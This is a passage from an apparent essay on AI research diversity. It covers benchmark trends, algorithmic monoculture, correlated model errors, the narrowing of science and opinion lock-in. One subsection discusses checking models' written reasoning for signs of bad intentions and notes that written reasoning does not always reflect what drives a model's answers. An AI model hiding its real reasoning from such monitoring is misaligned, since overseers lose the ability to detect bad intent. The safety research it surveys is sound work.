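| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Under 5% (at launch) | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, at launch) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The third version replaces the puzzles with small games whose rules the player must discover, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the tests, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the same model scored 99.9% with software OpenAI designed to manage the model's working memory. The 62.7% in the table is fairer for comparing models, because every company's model there uses the same basic software.

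These results rule out the claim that language models were stuck at 5%, but they don't show that size alone was enough, and on this point Frey was partly right. OpenAI trained o1, the model before o3, to reason step by step and gave it more computing time for each question. Knoop and Chollet called o1 the largest real improvement in a commercial model's ability to generalise since 2019, although they did not consider it a break with the broader approach. In the same talk, Chollet argued that language models cannot adapt even to slightly unfamiliar problems, which is hard to reconcile with the scores that followed.

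Some experiments separate the effect of a new method from that of a bigger model. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, had GPT-4o write about 2,000 programs for each ARC puzzle and kept those that reproduced the puzzle's examples. This solved 43% of a public set of puzzles, compared with roughly 10% for GPT-4o on its own. Each doubling of the number of programs added only about three percentage points.

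The Chinese company DeepSeek provided a cleaner test of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In January 2025 it reported that this training alone had raised one model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%, without making the model larger. Yang Yue and colleagues later found that models without such training could often solve the same problems if given enough attempts. Reinforcement learning may therefore mostly have made existing abilities more reliable, which is still a large improvement for most users.

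Much of the recent gain thus came from new methods of training and using transformers, while the basic design changed little. Railways were similarly inventive while keeping Stephenson's gauge. The gains are evidence against a stall, but AI might have advanced even faster with more varied designs. ARC scores can't settle that, because nobody knows how LeCun's world models would have performed with the same money and ten years of work.

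### If the leading approach is hard to oversee

Some people worry more about safety than about speed. Programmers don't write a neural network's rules, so even its developers often can't explain why it gave a particular answer. Fishman and Hancox-Li argue that combining methods from several fields into one large model tends to make the model more opaque, and that researchers still disagree about what counts as a good explanation. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that early decisions can redirect later AI development, including work on alignment, which aims to make systems act as people intend.

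A serious flaw in the current approach might become clear only after replacing it had become very expensive. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) points out that making an established approach more productive also makes it harder to abandon. In the earlier example, a safer design that needed three times as much computing power at the start would need 243 times as much after four years of neglect. A company could then be unable to afford a design it knew was easier to oversee while its competitors kept the old one. An unsafe product can also harm people who never bought it, so the profit motive that Liebowitz and Margolis rely on would do less to correct it than to correct a merely inferior product.

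This argument assumes that a safer design exists. The individual rules in a symbolic program are easier to inspect, but a system with 10,000 interacting rules is hard to understand too. Nobody has built a symbolic program that can do what current language models do. A new design could also make useless some of the tools researchers have spent years developing to study what happens inside transformers.

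Some alternatives might be harder to oversee. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which lets people or other programs check it for signs of bad intentions. In July 2025 Tomek Korbak and about 40 colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called this a valuable but fragile opportunity. Written reasoning doesn't always show what drives a model's answer. But a design that reasons entirely in numbers would leave no text to read, so people who care about safety might want AI to keep its present approach for longer.

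The field has changed its methods for safety reasons before, when the change also improved the product. Developers found it hard to write down a precise goal for a chatbot, so they began training models on people's judgements of which answers were better. By 2023 this was standard practice. Companies would probably need regulation or outside money to adopt a method that made models safer but slower or more expensive.

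Some funders already support such work. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, started the non-profit LawZero in 2025 with about $30 million. LawZero aims to build an AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a £59 million programme to develop AI that engineers can check for safety with mathematical proofs. Neither project has yet shown that its approach can match the leading models.

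The OECD essay proposes that governments support a wider variety of research by giving universities more computing power and data, funding projects outside deep learning and accepting that many will fail. Governments could also create tests that reward low energy use or other qualities that today's leading methods lack. The essay warns that officials may not know which projects to choose and that private spending is far larger than public spending. Lu and colleagues would change how the field judges papers. Some conferences require people who submit more papers to review more. In a simulation with 100 scientists, which Lu and colleagues present as an illustration and not a prediction, this rule gave the most prolific scientists more influence and narrowed the range of accepted work.

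Continuing research on an alternative costs much less than proving it at full scale. Small groups kept studying neural networks in the 1970s, and even the first transformers needed only eight graphics processors for a few days of training. Funders could therefore support many small projects and reserve one or two large trials for the designs whose results improve fastest as they grow. Comparing designs at several sizes would reduce the risk of rejecting a good one because it performs poorly when small. Measuring how easily people can oversee each design at those sizes would also show whether a safer one is falling behind while it is still affordable to help it catch up.

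## What if science and society rely on the same few AI models?

Even if AI researchers keep developing several designs, most people may use models from a few companies. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The obvious danger is a shared hidden weakness, like the one that left most of the American corn crop vulnerable in 1970. But a shared algorithm can also do harm in ordinary conditions, even if it is more accurate than what it replaces.

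### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can have its own recruiter rank the candidates or use an algorithm that gives every customer the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

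In this invented example, one of three candidates is much better than the other two. A recruiter ranks her first 60% of the time and last the other 40%, while the algorithm ranks her first 80% of the time and last the other 20%. The table shows the chance that each firm hires her.

| Rankings used | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Either firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 42% | 42% | 84% |
| Firm 1 uses the algorithm, firm 2 a recruiter | 56% | 36% | 92% |
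| Both use the algorithm | 40% | 40% | 80% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 40% chance of hiring the best candidate, down from 42% when both used recruiters. With separate recruiters, the second firm may spot a candidate the first one missed, but the algorithm gives both firms the same list, so the second firm repeats the first one's mistake.

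Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen however accurate the recruiters are, if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate lists disagree about the best candidate, the top name on either list must be better on average than the second name on it. Second, the firm that hires last must do better when its competitor's list is less accurate. The algorithm must also be only moderately better than the recruiters. In the example above, two firms sharing an algorithm would do better than two firms with recruiters if the algorithm put the best candidate first more than 84% of the time.

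The result also depends on the kind of mistake the algorithm makes. If its mistakes put the best candidate second instead of last, one of two firms sharing it would always hire her. Kleinberg and Raghavan find that in one standard model of ranking, sharing an algorithm does no harm.

The losses they calculate are small. In one case with three candidates, the people hired are worth about 4% less in total than if both firms had used recruiters. In a case with three firms, the loss is about 0.2%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. It leaves open how large the loss could be in other models of algorithmic monoculture.

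### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Firms could avoid repeating one another's mistakes by buying from different suppliers, but only if the suppliers' models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. This excludes the many questions on which two accurate models agree simply because both are right.

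| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, on average | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer if models guessed | 13% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often. But the more accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. According to Kim and colleagues' regression for the second set, two models of average accuracy from different companies choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If both are one standard deviation more accurate, they do so about 74% of the time.

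Some of this agreement may come from the questions. Good models may choose the same wrong answer because it is especially tempting or nearly right. A faulty answer key would also make models appear to share mistakes, because two models that both gave the right answer would both be marked wrong. Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6% of the questions in MMLU, the collection behind these tests, contain errors. Faulty questions account for a larger share of accurate models' mistakes, so they could partly explain why agreement rises with accuracy. They are less likely to explain why models from the same company agree more.

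Kim and colleagues cite 2025 work by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, who used a different measure and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Models also resemble each other on tasks without a right answer. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett found that different models' responses to creative tasks were much more alike than different people's. Later in 2025, Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, and most answers compared it to a river or a weaver.

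Shared errors also make it harder to use one model to check another. Suppose one model answers 100 questions and a second marks them by comparing them with its own answers. The first model gets 60 right and the second gets 80 right, including 55 that both get right. Both are wrong on 15 questions, and on nine of those they choose the same wrong answer. The second model accepts those nine along with the 55, so it gives the first a score of 64 instead of 60. Kim and colleagues found that models used as markers inflated scores in this way, especially for models from the marker's own company.

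#### What shared errors do to job applicants

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, about 0.3% would get no interviews. When the firms used a variety of models, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model for the same job, 75% would get none, because every firm would interview the same people. Some of those left out may be unsuited to the job, so a lower figure is not always better.

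Firms usually keep looking until they fill a post, so the researchers ran a second simulation in which each firm hired one person. Firms that all used one randomly chosen model were less likely to hire the best applicants, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory predicts. But firms did best when they used the latest model from each AI company. Although these models had more errors in common than a random selection did, their greater accuracy more than made up for it.

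When all the firms used the same model, applicants who got a job were more likely to get one they wanted. The favoured applicants received several offers and could choose among them, and the firms they turned down then made offers to the remaining applicants. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of people who can apply widely. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job if firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely if they shared a model.

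These results come from a small set of résumés, and people's ratings were the standard of quality for only some of them. They suggest that a firm should not give up much accuracy just to be different. They do not show what would happen if someone discovered a trick that fooled every leading model, which is closer to the danger that corn growers faced. Kim and colleagues recommend that the organisations that publish model rankings also report which models make the same mistakes. This would take little extra work, since they already have the models' answers, and it would help users choose a second model that is a useful check on the first.

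### Does AI narrow the range of science?

Firms that are hiring compete for the same people, but scientists can work on different problems. If AI draws them to the same ones, discoveries elsewhere may come later or not at all. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, from older statistical learning methods to chatbots. The model identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75% of the total, and its choices mostly matched those of human experts.

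Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Among junior scientists who went on to lead a research project, those who used AI did so after 7.3 years on average, compared with 8.7 years for those who did not.

Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics using software that places each paper in a mathematical space, with papers on similar subjects close together. They repeatedly drew samples of papers that used AI and samples of papers that did not, then compared how much of the space each covered. The papers that used AI typically covered 4.63% less. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 smaller fields.

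They also found that papers citing the same earlier work were 22% less likely to cite one another if that work used AI. Hao and colleagues call this pattern "lonely crowds", in which many scientists work around a popular paper without building on one another's results. Some of them may be duplicating work without knowing it. However, the research that followed from a single AI paper covered slightly more ground than the research that followed from a single non-AI paper. The narrowing therefore comes from where AI papers start rather than from the research that follows them.

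#### Cause or selection?

Productive scientists in well-funded laboratories may be quicker to adopt AI, which could explain why scientists who use it have an advantage. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers, so this explanation is less likely to account for all of it. But the comparison cannot remove differences in ambition, skill or equipment that do not show up in a publication record, and Hao and colleagues accept that they have not fully established cause and effect.

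The evidence that AI narrowed science as a whole is weaker. The 4.63% figure compares two groups of papers, not the range of science before and after AI arrived. If scientists without AI study 100 topics and scientists with AI study 95 of them, science still covers all 100. It narrows only if AI draws people away from the other five until nobody studies them. Fewer than 1% of papers used AI over the whole period, so most topics could have kept their researchers.

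The measurement method may also explain part of the difference. Papers that use neural networks share vocabulary and cite some of the same technical work, so the software may place them closer together even when their subjects are very different.

The availability of data is a more convincing reason to expect narrowing. Hao and colleagues found that scientists adopted AI most in areas that already had plenty of data, while a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding made little difference. Any powerful analytical tool could have this effect, which resembles the crowding in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, where each researcher sensibly takes the most rewarding problem. Questions about the origins of natural phenomena often have little data, so scientists may postpone them.

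Other studies also find that research that uses AI is concentrated, but not that it is unoriginal. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) examined 227 million works from 46 fields and found that research using AI was confined to relatively few topics. This research was also cited more and, in most fields, retracted more often. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) found that papers using AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity, measured by combining novelty with citations. Papers that applied existing AI tools mostly stood out for combining existing knowledge in unusual ways, while those that adapted AI to a particular problem more often introduced new terms.

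These findings can all be true, because a thousand papers may each combine ideas in a new way and still be about the same few subjects. Citations are also a doubtful sign of usefulness if, as Castro-Torres and colleagues think, papers get extra citations just for using AI.

Most of this evidence is about older methods, because chatbots have been widely used only since late 2022. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) compares fields that had used more AI before then with fields that had used less. It finds no clear difference in how the breadth or depth of researchers' work changed afterwards. Ding and colleagues cite early evidence from the US National Institutes of Health that grant proposals written with AI were more likely to be funded but less distinctive. If funders keep rewarding such proposals, the effect on what scientists study may appear only when the research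 is finished.

### When models learn from people who learn from models

Scientists and the public may also come to agree because their opinions pass through the same models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI companies train models on what people say, people adopt some of the models' opinions, and companies then train new models on what people now say. The paper uses "lock-in" for a belief that has become dominant and hard to dislodge, even if false. This differs from technological lock-in, because a person can change their mind without waiting for anyone else.

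In one mathematical model, an AI and many people estimate an unknown number. Everyone takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement in each period. The people tell the AI what they believe, and the AI combines their beliefs and reports the result. The people treat this report as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same measurements again.

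The outcome depends on how much weight the AI gives to each person's belief, λ₁, and how much weight each person gives to the AI's, λ₂. A weight of 1 means accepting the other's stated confidence in full. If there are *N* − 1 people, the evidence behind their beliefs returns to them multiplied by

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂

If this number is less than 1, old evidence counts for less with each round trip, and new measurements correct the group's mistakes. If it is more than 1, the weight of old evidence grows faster than new evidence can arrive. The group then becomes ever more certain of an answer based mainly on its earliest measurements, and will almost certainly never reach the true answer.

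For example, with 100 people and both weights at 0.08, the product is 0.64, and after ten round trips a piece of evidence has about 1% of its original weight. With both weights at 0.12, the product is 1.44, and after ten round trips the same evidence has about 38 times its original weight.

The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because a false answer can be very close to the truth. In the second case, the group still averages the early measurements of 100 people, so its error would typically be only about 4% of the usual error in a single measurement. The harm would be more serious if the early measurements shared a bias or the truth later changed, because people would be too confident to respond to new evidence. Qiu and colleagues also point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so a large population does not automatically cross the threshold.

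#### Simulated opinions and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues then used a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to simulate 100 people. Each simulated person held an opinion on a question from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, they consulted an "authority", which was the same model with access to everyone's opinions, and revised their own opinion. On all four questions, the group's opinions ended up close to one extreme, around 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

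People who hear only a summary of one another's views will tend to converge even without AI. The move to an extreme is more interesting, but it could come from the tendencies of GPT-4.1-Nano, which simulated every person. The simulated people also received no new facts about the question. The simulation therefore shows how opinions might converge, but it is poor evidence of how quickly real people would converge.

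The study's evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over a year. The study measured how closely related the concepts in people's messages were, concentrating on the 2.5% that dealt most with morality, politics or religion. If the hypothesis is right, the variety of concepts should fall over time, and start falling faster when a new version of the model arrives.

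The variety of these moral and political concepts fell over the year in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to the older GPT-3.5. The main measure turned downwards each of the three times the website switched to a new version. Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users, allowing for differences between them. They estimated that new versions reduced variety on all six measures, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

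A new version of a chatbot could also change what people use it for. Someone who starts using it for programming may mention fewer political ideas without having changed any political opinion. Messages are an indirect record of beliefs, and a fall in variety does not show that the remaining beliefs are false. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and suggest experiments that would randomly alter the answers people receive. AI companies could run these most easily because they control the chatbots.

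Companies can also weaken the feedback, for example by training models on mathematics or programming problems with checkable answers, which provide information that does not come from users' opinions. This is harder for morality or politics, where the feedback is more worrying.

### Will automated research widen or narrow the search?

AI systems that propose and test ideas could widen or narrow the range of science more than chatbots do. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* considers both possibilities but focuses on the risk of narrowing. It argues that because AI learns from the existing scientific record, it may mostly recombine ideas from the approaches that already dominate. Most scientists also use AI to solve problems faster within their current framework, which gives them less reason to leave that framework.

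But the scientific record also contains abandoned ideas. The essay describes how the engineer Haithem Taha and his colleagues used a nineteenth-century principle of mechanics, which was available to the pioneers of flight, to develop a new theory of why wings produce lift. This took Taha years of reading about the subject's history. An AI could compare thousands of forgotten methods with current problems, and it has no career or reputation tied to any of them.

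This last advantage may be smaller than it seems. Companies train models partly on people's judgements of good answers, so a model can learn to prefer respectable ideas even without a career to protect. The essay is conceptual and offers no measurements of which tendency is stronger.

AI could also make new methods easier to try, which is a simpler reason for optimism. In the earlier example, a researcher who left an established method for an untried one needed nine projects to make up for the losses from three trials. If AI cut those losses to a third, five projects would be enough, and a researcher who expected to run eight would have a reason to try the new method. AI helps most when a computer can run the whole test, and much less when a neglected idea needs a new telescope or ten years of observations.

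AI also makes familiar work easier, so it could shift research either toward or away from novel topics. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports that Gans has modelled this choice too. He finds that AI of limited or moderate ability favours small advances in well-understood areas, where it helps most. In his model, scientists turn to more novel research only once AI can reach further beyond existing knowledge. Even then, more variety is not always better for progress, because discoveries become more thinly spread and offer less to build on, which can slow growth.

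#### How varied are machine-made ideas?

Asking a model for more ideas does not necessarily produce more variety. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had a language model propose 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics, and only about 200 per topic were distinct. If 1,000 laboratories each took one idea from such a list, an average of at least five laboratories would work on each chosen idea.

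Expert reviewers rated the best of the model's ideas as more novel than ideas from human researchers. In a 2025 follow-up, other researchers carried out ideas from both groups, and once reviewers saw the results, their ratings fell much further for the model's ideas than for the human ones. An idea that looks original on paper may therefore add less useful variety than expected. These experiments used models from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

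A program that learns from its own results can also get stuck. In one common method, a language model writes algorithms, a computer tests them, and the model is given the best ones as examples before it tries again. *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents* (2026) argues that when the best solution needs specialised knowledge, these examples can steer the model away from it, and each round then reinforces the bias. In tests with a small model, two such systems stopped improving and did worse than the same model without the earlier examples. Running many copies of such a system would not help much if they all started from the same examples.

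People still choose which ideas to pursue, and their choices can narrow research even when a model offers a wide range. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), scientists rated research ideas from AI and said which they would adopt. The strongest single influence was how closely an idea resembled their own. The study also analyses 39 million papers in medicine and social science, and reports that AI at first widened the range of knowledge in medicine and later reduced it. Neither result shows how scientists would choose if trials were almost free.

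Laboratories could try several models or start separate searches from different examples, but this may add less variety than it appears to if the models share errors. They could also set aside some automated trials for ideas that neither the models nor the scientists rate highly. Most of these trials would fail, but they would show whether the ratings were missing good ideas. Hao and colleagues suggest building AI that helps scientists make new kinds of observation, so that research can move into areas with little data.
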